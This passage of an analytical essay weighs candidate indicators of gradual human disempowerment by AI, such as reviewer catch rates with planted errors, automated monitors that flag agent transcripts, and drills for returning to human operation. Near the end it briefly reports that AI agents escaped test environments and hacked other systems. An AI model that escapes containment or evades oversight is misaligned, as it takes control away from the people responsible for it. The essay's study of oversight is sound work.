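The override rate is 1.6% in both versions of year 5, but 4 wrong decisions per 1,000 get through in the first and 84 in the second. Planting errors, as the forum post suggests, reveals the difference. Airport security already tests screeners this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

A commenter on the post points out that the method will favor failures that are easy to anticipate and stage. It also misses failures that happen after a reviewer notices the problem, such as an organization acting slowly or staff staying silent for fear of liability. A better test would follow the planted case to its outcome. In a welfare office, it would check whether a wrongful demand for money sent to a family was actually withdrawn, not only whether a clerk clicked "reject".

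Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest a similar check on real work, comparing defects in AI-generated output that received different levels of review. If closely reviewed code had as many defects as unreviewed code, the review might be achieving little. But teams probably review the riskiest code most closely, which could hide a real benefit of review.

The researchers Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi raise two concerns, also reported by EconoTimes, that explain why catch rates might fall before anything visibly goes wrong. People constantly asked to approve an agent's actions may stop reading the requests, and long periods of automation may erode the skills needed for supervision. A falling catch rate would be an early sign of both problems and would also be evidence against the ordinary-technology view, which relies on people being able to supervise AI effectively.

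No national figure exists for override rates or catch rates. The closest published numbers come from Anthropic's September measurements and mostly concern software checking software. According to IT之家, an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions that the company analyzed for August, or more than 21,000 actions. Another monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most serious, about one in 2,000, to human reviewers. That may be a sensible use of scarce attention, but it makes the quality of human oversight depend heavily on which transcripts the monitor sends.

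### Decisions without approval

An organization gives AI authority before the AI uses it, so changes in formal permissions can be an early warning. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that AI companies keep lists of what their systems may do with different levels of human approval, including none. A welfare office could do the same. If it later allowed its system to stop a family's payments without a human signature, that would be a significant change, even if no payments stopped that month.

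The total amount AI spends without approval, one of the metrics Kulveit and colleagues propose, would be much less useful on its own. Trading programs and automatic stock-ordering systems have long spent large sums without anyone approving each purchase. The figure would need to weight decisions more heavily when they are important and hard to undo. No official statistical series does this, and the little evidence available comes from inside one company or from its customers.

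People are bringing important decisions to AI but mostly not leaving them to it. In one of Anthropic's studies of its own staff, most employees used Claude frequently but said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* summarizes a later Stanford study of how other people use Claude, based on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. More than half of the conversations that involved an actionable task were about something consequential or high-stakes, but human-led collaboration was still the most common pattern.

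Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, offer a more exact way to track who decides. A coalition is decisive if its members can get their way whatever everyone else wants, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

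Suppose three people sit on an appeals panel and decide by majority vote. Any two of them form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are three such coalitions, all human. If the panel adds two AI systems with votes, any three of the five members can decide, which makes ten coalitions, only one of them entirely human. The AI systems can't decide anything without a human vote, but if they vote together, the people can outvote them only by being unanimous.

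Few institutions would give software a formal vote. Moon and Boudreaux describe two other ways people can lose influence: institutions can remove them from decisions, or AI can shape the options that reach them. A panel of three people might keep every vote while software chose which appeals they saw, and counting votes would not reveal their loss of influence.

One model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could just as well be three generals as three AI systems, so a shrinking number of coalitions doesn't show whether AI or a small group of people is taking over. Researchers also have to measure who belongs to the coalitions.

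### The ability to go back

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations also assess whether they could restore human decision-making. Restoring it requires people with the expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and forums for deliberation. Of all the candidate indicators, the ability to go back is the most closely connected to the thesis, because losing it is part of what makes disempowerment permanent. It is also distinct from adoption, as the example of the two tax offices shows.

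Institutions could use drills to measure how well they can still work without the software. For a week, an office might have staff process a random sample of claims without it and record how many staff it needed, how long decisions took, and how many were wrong. Hospitals already practice working without their electronic records. A drill can reveal lost skills years before an emergency does, although a one-week drill might overstate an office's ability if it brought in retired staff to help.

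A failed drill wouldn't always be a bad sign. Few large employers could calculate their payroll by hand, but they still control it because they can replace the software, change its rules or hire another company. The drill should also test whether the office could carry out a different policy or switch to another supplier within a reasonable time. An office that can't process claims by hand but can change the eligibility rules in a week has kept the more important kind of control.

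Nobody publishes such results for a representative set of institutions. RAND researchers are developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making, and these could eventually provide some of the missing results.

The verdicts below are judgments of degree, and better data could change several of them.

| Trend | Part of the process? | Early? | Different under the ordinary-technology view? | More than adoption? | Verdict | Main confounder |
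|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of income | Yes | No | Weakly | Yes | Coincident | A decline that began before modern AI |
| Young workers' employment in exposed jobs | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Useful early sign | Interest rates and pandemic hiring |
| Business and worker adoption | Indirectly | Yes | Only its speed | No | Background figure | Trivial use counts the same as important use |
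| Share of AI research that AI leads | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Leading for AI's abilities, less so for control | Ratings by the company's own models |
| How often people overrule AI | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | Yes | Ambiguous alone, strong with planted errors | Better AI also lowers the rate |
| Spending and decisions without approval | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, if weighted by importance | Promising | Long-established, low-stakes automation |
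| Ability to return to human operation | Yes | Yes, with drills | Yes | Yes | Strongest candidate, but unmeasured | Harmless loss of obsolete skills |
| States' dependence on taxes from work | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Coincident or lagging | Changes in tax law |

The strongest candidates for leading indicators have the least data. Governments and companies collect employment and adoption figures for other reasons. But to measure its ability to go back to working without algorithmic systems, an institution has to interrupt its own work and risk an embarrassing result.

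### Scandals and lines of code

Counts of scandals do badly on all four tests. They mostly record tools that work poorly, they come late, both views predict them, and they rise with wider use and more press attention. A scandal can still lead investigators to something worth measuring, such as how many appeals an office ignored, but then the measurement is the indicator.

The share of code that AI writes is a harder case. The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* in June 2026, and by September the share was above 90%, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in October. The trend moved early and fast. It has some connection to the thesis, because engineers whom AI replaces lose leverage over their employers. It is also somewhat surprising to someone who expects slow change, though a company that builds coding tools is a very atypical adopter.

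The amount of code AI writes fails as a measure of its control because writing code is different from deciding what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 coding sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people typically made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so more delegation was at least partly a sign of a more capable user.

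In an older precedent, programmers stopped writing most machine code by hand decades ago, when compilers began to produce it from languages that people find easier to read. Chan, Padarath and colleagues use this comparison to show how automation can let people build more complicated things that still behave roughly as intended. The share of machine code written by compilers would have approached 100%, but it would have been weak evidence about who controlled the software industry.

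Research hasn't sped up in proportion to the code AI writes, either. In August 2026, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, even though Claude was already writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Other parts of the work still depended on people or computing power.

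A better trend to watch is how good AI is at planning. In an experiment described by The Next Web, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's judgment held up against the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If people began to hand those choices over to AI in their daily work, that would be much more relevant to the disempowerment thesis than AI writing the last few percent of code.

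### Combining the trends in an index

Several groups have considered tracking disempowerment with a single number, which would be convenient for journalists and legislators. In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a project by some of his co-authors to create a Gradual Disempowerment Index. The project aims to turn the paper's thesis into concrete questions so that experts and skilled forecasters can record their predictions. Duvenaud said that people who disagree currently have to write their own paper or go on a podcast.

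The questions have proved hard to write because they require defining what it means for a group of people to want something and be unable to get it. Duvenaud once suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, since a steep fall might mean that people had withdrawn from one another into virtual reality, but it could also mean that public health had improved. Conditions may also look excellent until late in the process. Duvenaud compares this to a turkey that gains more evidence of the farmer's good will each day it is fed, until the farmer slaughters it.

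Other projects measure related trends. *Tracking AI Influence*, a small public dashboard, collects indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and social life. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a combined measure of how much power different groups have to shape AI, which would be better at detecting power passing to a few companies. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) concludes that no single indicator can capture an economy of AI agents and robots. It looks at investment, business adoption, robot installations and data centers' electricity use, all of which could rise steeply even if people remained firmly in charge.

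Any index also needs weights, and the weights can determine the result. Suppose an index gives a society three scores from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean more human control.

| Invented score | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Need for human labor | 80 | 60 |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | 50 | 70 |
| Ability to return to human operation | 70 | 55 |
| Index with equal weights | 66.7 | 61.7 |
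| Index with double weight on reviewers | 62.5 | 63.8 |

People are losing control if the weights are equal, but gaining it if the reviewers get double weight. No statistical method can determine which weights are right, because the choice depends on how much each kind of control matters.

Averaging causes a worse problem if high scores on some components can't make up for a low score on another. A society that scored 100, 100 and 0 would have the same index as in year 1, 66.7, although it could no longer return to human operation at all. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state support one another, so it is especially important that an index not hide a collapse in one of them. The designer could report the lowest score instead of the average, but then one badly measured component could determine the result.

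A technical paper from the United Nations Development Programme proposes one index for the gaps between women and men and another for women's empowerment, because a gap can be narrow simply because both are doing badly. Relative and absolute disempowerment probably need separate measures too, since an average of the two could hide a large change in one.

Once rewards or penalties depend on an index, people will also try to improve the number without improving what it measures, a problem often called Goodhart's law. A company that had to show human approval could have staff press an approval button all day. A minimum override rate would encourage reviewers to reject some good recommendations at random. Duvenaud expects far stranger disputes, such as over who counts as human. If a law guaranteed people a certain share of the economy, combinations of human and machine might claim to be people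 and collect most of that share.

Testing reviewers with planted errors is fairly hard to game if someone outside the office writes the errors, keeps them secret and changes them often. The office could still cheat by warning its reviewers that a test was coming, so the testers would have to arrive unannounced.

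## Observations that would count against the thesis

An unannounced test of an office's reviewers settles little unless both sides say beforehand which result would count against their view. Otherwise, if the reviewers do well, a defender of the thesis can reply that it is still early, which critics of AI risk arguments are especially tired of hearing. If the reviewers do badly, a skeptic can blame poor training.

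*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI built with current methods would develop alien goals and, once strong enough, kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that this theory has no consequences that people could check in today's systems. Barnett and colleagues ask only for such consequences, not for a murderous superintelligence as proof. They compare the theory to the suspicion that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office, which is possible but shouldn't be believed without specific evidence.

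The three founded Mechanize, a company that hopes to automate all valuable work in the economy, so they have a stake in the answer. So do people who earn their living by warning about AI, as a reader pointed out under the essay. We can't judge whether the charge is true from either side's stake in it.

### Whether the charge applies here

Barnett and colleagues were writing about a sudden takeover. Gradual disempowerment is easier to test because it depends largely on why governments and companies treat people well, and researchers can study those institutions now. It doesn't depend on an AI's hidden goals.

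In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series on what happens when powerful institutions stop needing people's work, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine quote Barnett's guess that human wages have roughly a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level before 2045, and a two-in-three chance before 2125. Such a fall wouldn't prove that people had been disempowered, since they might live on investments or state payments and keep their political influence. But they would lose one of their main sources of leverage.

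The charge that the thesis cannot be refuted is partly right. In its usual form, the thesis is only that AI progress could end human control, with no date given, and such a claim is very hard to refute. It is also compatible with both good and bad living conditions, since Kulveit and colleagues think that growth and apparent prosperity may hide the loss of influence. A forecast that disempowerment will happen unless people change course is hard to refute too, because if people are still in charge in 2060, a defender can always credit some law or protest with preventing it. Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that claims about people losing the ability to advocate for themselves are "very vague".

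One reader of Barnett's essay defended untested arguments in general. The reader wrote that dangerous behavior may not appear until AI is very capable, and that when researchers produce it earlier on purpose, critics dismiss the demonstration as artificial. That is a reasonable complaint about some critics, but a logical argument is only as reliable as its premises, and we can't deduce how a ministry behaves once it no longer needs clerks.

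A better defense is that waiting is a poor test of any claim that something will eventually happen, even a true one. A quiet year doesn't disprove a geologist's claim that a fault will rupture someday. We believe geologists because they have measured how strain builds up and have seen other faults rupture. Nobody has seen another civilization automate itself, so we have to judge the thesis by testing its parts.

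### Testing the premises

Each of the six claims behind the thesis has at least one observation that would weaken it.

| Claim | Observation that would weaken it | When people could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Large systems now serve people fairly well | Most democracies already ignore what majorities want | Now |
| Their need for human labor and thought helps keep them that way | States serve and listen to groups whose work they don't need | Now, in part |
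| Needing people less reduces people's control | Workers keep their bargaining power in a sector where AI can do nearly all the work | A few early cases soon, most after wider automation |
| AI pursues harmful incentives more effectively than people do | AI sales agents on commission do no more harm to customers than human ones | Now |
| Drift in one system spreads to the others | Voters keep strict rules on AI companies even as the companies grow much richer | Over the next decade |
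| If the systems drift together, people end up disempowered | Institutions take powers back from AI that works well, at an acceptable cost | Mostly after wider automation |

Retired people offer an easy and rather neglected test of the claim about labor. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and politicians court them. This suggests that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. A defender of the thesis can answer that pensioners have working children, that today's workers expect to retire, and that the state still depends on those workers. That answer is plausible, but if it is right, support for pensioners should be weaker where they have fewer ties to people in work.

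The test of bargaining power has to concern the people AI could replace. If a port needs only five technicians, and those five can stop every crane, they may negotiate excellent pay while the thousand dockworkers who used to work there have no influence. It also matters whether employers still need the workers when the dispute happens. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI, but studios still needed writers, so the outcome is weak evidence about bargaining after replacement. A union that won a similar dispute when the employer could easily have done without its members would be much better evidence against the thesis.

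For sales agents, a lower rate of harm alone wouldn't refute the claim, because the claim is about outcomes getting worse. An AI that misleads a smaller share of its customers than a human salesperson does can still do more damage if it sells ten times as much.

Whether an institution can take decisions back from an algorithm is the most important test and the easiest to fudge. Amazon dropping a hiring tool that didn't work is weak evidence that an institution could give up one that did. The relevant case is a system that is cheap, accurate and popular with managers, but that people remove because they want to make the decisions themselves. Someone also has to set in advance how much expense and delay is acceptable. A ministry might, for example, accept spending up to a year's running costs and six months of delays. Without such limits, skeptics and defenders of the thesis will disagree about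 whether the same reversal was affordable.

### Oil states

States funded by oil are the closest existing examples of states that don't need their citizens' work or taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them in support of the thesis. People who pay no taxes have less reason to take part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

Drago and Laine build on the same comparison, putting oil's share of state revenue at about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They say we will know the "intelligence curse" is taking hold when other countries' revenues begin to look like this, with AI companies in the place of oil.

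This is a poor warning sign because, by the figures in *The Intelligence Curse*, it is already present in Norway, where people are rich and can vote their government out. But Norway isn't a strong counterexample to the thesis either, because about 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil and the state still needs nurses, teachers and soldiers. A commenter on the essays adds that Norway and Congo, which the essays also discuss, differ in too many other ways to make a useful comparison.

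Drago and Laine also quote a comparison of two more closely matched countries by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person from 1995 to 2014, slightly above $8,000, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty. Neither ruler relied much on taxing the public, so reliance on taxes can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend according to the threats they see to their hold on power.

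Oman is evidence against absolute but not relative disempowerment, since Omanis gained public services without gaining the power to replace the sultan. If the government funds hospitals because it fears unrest, AI may threaten that funding, since Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and policing to make revolt much harder.

Oil states allow only a partial test for now, because they all still depend on human soldiers and officials. Researchers could follow individual countries as oil's share of revenue rises and falls, and check whether governments are less likely to do what majorities want when the share is higher. If responsiveness barely changed in countries where the share went from 10% to 60%, the argument from taxes would be much weaker.

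Theorists also disagree about what competition between states would do. Kulveit and colleagues cite researchers who argue that rivalry forces states to adopt whatever is effective, whether or not it is good for people. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud described a game-theory model offered in reply, in which two rival powers reach a stable balance while still spending a lot on welfare. One observation that would bear on this disagreement is whether the United States and China cut social spending as they put more money into AI.

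### Rising wages and quiet years

Rising wages are not evidence against the thesis, at least not early on. Kulveit and colleagues include a chart, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks and then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

This can happen, for example, in a hypothetical economy with 100 workers and 300 machines. Each unit of output takes one day of work, spread over many tasks that must all be done. Workers can do any task, machines can do only the automated ones, and both work at the same speed.

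| Share of tasks that only people can do | Daily output | Output added by one more worker |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 200 | 2 |
| 30% | 333 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 400 | 1 |

In the middle rows, machines are plentiful and workers are scarce, so automation makes each worker more valuable. In the last row, there are more than enough people for the tasks that require them, and the rest work alongside the machines, so one more worker is worth exactly as much as one more machine. If machines keep getting cheaper, pay can fall too.

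Falling wages wouldn't confirm the thesis either. Drago and Laine mention another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which the share of tasks that resist automation drops sharply and then levels off. In that scenario, wages plunge and later recover. Average pay is much less informative than the pay of people in jobs that AI can already do almost entirely.

A run of scandals doesn't confirm the thesis, since the rival view predicts them too, and a quiet year doesn't refute it. Suppose, with invented figures, that disempowerment has a 2% chance of becoming obvious in any given year if the thesis is true. A year in which it doesn't become obvious is 98% likely under the thesis and certain under the rival view, so someone who gives the thesis a 20% probability would lower it to 19.7%. Ten such years would reduce it to about 17%, and fifty to about 8%. Quiet years therefore count only against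 someone who has committed to a rate. A defender who won't name one never has to lower the estimate, and Barnett and colleagues' complaint is fair on this point.

### Inferring safety from missing harms

Some skeptics infer much more from an absence of evidence. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) observes that sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good imagined machines designing ever better machines, nobody had seen AI sustain that process or develop dangerous goals that engineers couldn't correct. El Louadi concludes that this "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about near-term catastrophe.

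Citing this absence against the thesis repeats the mistake of citing a welfare scandal for it, because both were likely whichever view is right. El Louadi criticizes the book by Yudkowsky and Soares and the AI 2027 scenario, which placed the critical events in 2027. Those events would almost certainly not have happened by November 2025 even if the scenario were perfectly accurate. The sixty years since Good proposed his idea don't add much evidence either, since for most of that time computers were far too weak to test it.

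The absence of something is good evidence against a theory that gave us reason to expect it by now. El Louadi makes an argument of this kind. If AI were beginning to improve itself, progress should accelerate, but El Louadi's estimate of models' prediction error fell along a smooth line through the third quarter of 2025. That was a reasonable point at the time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation organization METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, but anyone who relied on the smooth line should now be less confident.

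El Louadi also points out that yearly gains on a well-known test of knowledge shrank from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, even though research spending rose steeply. But no model can score above 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum.

Most of this has little bearing on gradual disempowerment. El Louadi regards job displacement and the concentration of power as real and urgent, and both are much closer than a hostile superintelligence to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Even for these harms, the line between observation and speculation is less clear than El Louadi suggests. El Louadi lists more than 300 million jobs at risk under "current impact", but that figure is a prediction about losses that may never happen.

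### Jedlička's critique

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects to the thesis more directly in *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios include only reinforcing feedback, in which a change leads to more of the same, as when companies that profit from replacing people spend the money on lobbying for weaker rules. In Jedlička's view, these scenarios leave out balancing feedback, in which a change provokes its own correction, as when layoffs lead to strikes, and the people in them slide toward catastrophe without much resistance.

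Jedlička expects people to disagree about what AI means for them, and some to organize. Those who feel that a machine is restricting their freedom may resist it for that reason alone. Countries with different laws and traditions will respond differently, which makes a single "global and permanent" loss of control less likely.

The forecast could also prove false because people believed it. Expectations can affect outcomes, as when a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to, and the expectation of losing control to AI could mobilize people in time to prevent it. Jedlička calls a sufficiently powerful reaction of this kind a "social singularity", a break in society that is caused by anticipating advanced AI and changes the technology's course.

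Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances at some length and argue that these would fail, so the claim that they leave out balancing feedback is too strong. The disagreement is about how strong the corrections are. In one of their examples, a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs. This repairs the economic problem, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, so their safety rests on the state staying benevolent. Kulveit and colleagues also expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because companies will work harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them, and countries that hold back may lose ground to those that don't.

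Past revolts don't settle whether unrest would interrupt disempowerment. Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811–1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, but concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. Jedlička also accepts that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it opposed.

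### Resistance in 2026

On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

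Residents who vote against a data center exercise real collective control, whether or not AI companies need their labor. That counts somewhat against the claim that people lose control as they become less necessary.

But the votes restored control over land, not over AI. Opponents worried about electricity bills and about water and air pollution. A company that loses in one town can build in another. The International Energy Agency still projects that data centers worldwide will double their electricity use by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). The agency attributes the limits on growth to slow grid connections and equipment shortages. If local refusals became common enough to lower that projection, they would be much stronger evidence for Jedlička.

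California acted faster, barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11 after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

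A state took back a permission even though the company could point to a very good safety record. This fully restored control over that use, at least for now. Restoring it was easy because people can still drive themselves and human taxi drivers are still available. In a city that had gone fifteen years without either, the same ban would be a harder test of whether control can be restored.

The European Union has the broadest powers but has used them least. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations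 of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing.

So far the EU has neither restored control nor slowed any particular use. A fine would show that it can punish a company. It would count more against the thesis if the Commission withdrew a model that European hospitals, banks and ministries used every day, and those institutions coped.

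Jedlička is right that a forecast in which nobody objects already looks wrong. But the resistance of 2026 is only modest evidence against the thesis itself, because the people resisting still had most of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. Resistance would be stronger evidence if it stopped a profitable and useful activity in several countries at once, without the activity moving elsewhere.

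### Four model predictions

The predictions below are illustrations. Neither camp has endorsed them, and the thresholds are guesses that better data should replace. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects to adoption figures, so none of the predictions measures how much people use AI.

| Measure | Date | Expected under the thesis | Expected under the ordinary-technology view |
|---|---|---|---|
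| Share of the data-center restrictions approved by American voters in November 2026 that courts and higher levels of government have left in force | November 2030 | Under 40% | Over 70% |
| Of 30 randomly chosen public offices where AI makes final decisions, the number that can apply a new rule without it within 90 days, at no more than twice the usual cost | End of 2031 | Under 10 | Over 20 |
| In workplaces where AI can do at least 90% of the tasks, the share of formal disputes over pay or staffing that workers at least partly win, compared with 2026 | End of 2032 | Down by more than half | Down by less than a fifth |
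| In democracies where taxes on work have fallen by at least 10 percentage points as a share of revenue, the share of majority-backed proposals that become law within four years | End of 2036 | Down by more than 15 points | Down by less than 5 points |

A result between the two thresholds would favor neither view. The predictions about workplaces and taxes apply only if automation gets that far, and if it doesn't, they support neither view. The dispute figures could mislead if workers stopped bringing cases they expected to lose, so researchers would also need to track the number of disputes.

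The choice of questions is also a weakness. Duvenaud has run into this problem while helping to train a language model only on text written before about 1930. Having the model predict later headlines would test the forecasting method on known history before anyone applies it to the 2030s. But a question can reveal its answer. Duvenaud observes that if a visitor from the future asked whether you were worried about Lithuania invading Canada, you would start to worry. The four measures above also concern places where somebody already suspects trouble, so a fair set would include some that a skeptic had picked.

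Even a clear result should usually change people's minds only a little. Suppose that more than 70% of the data-center restrictions survive until 2030, an outcome that was 75% likely under the ordinary-technology view and 50% likely under the thesis. The likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.75, or about 0.67, so someone who gave the thesis a 20% chance should lower that to about 14%. If instead fewer than 40% survived, and this was 30% likely under the thesis and 10% likely under the ordinary-technology view, the same person should raise their estimate from 20% to about 43%.
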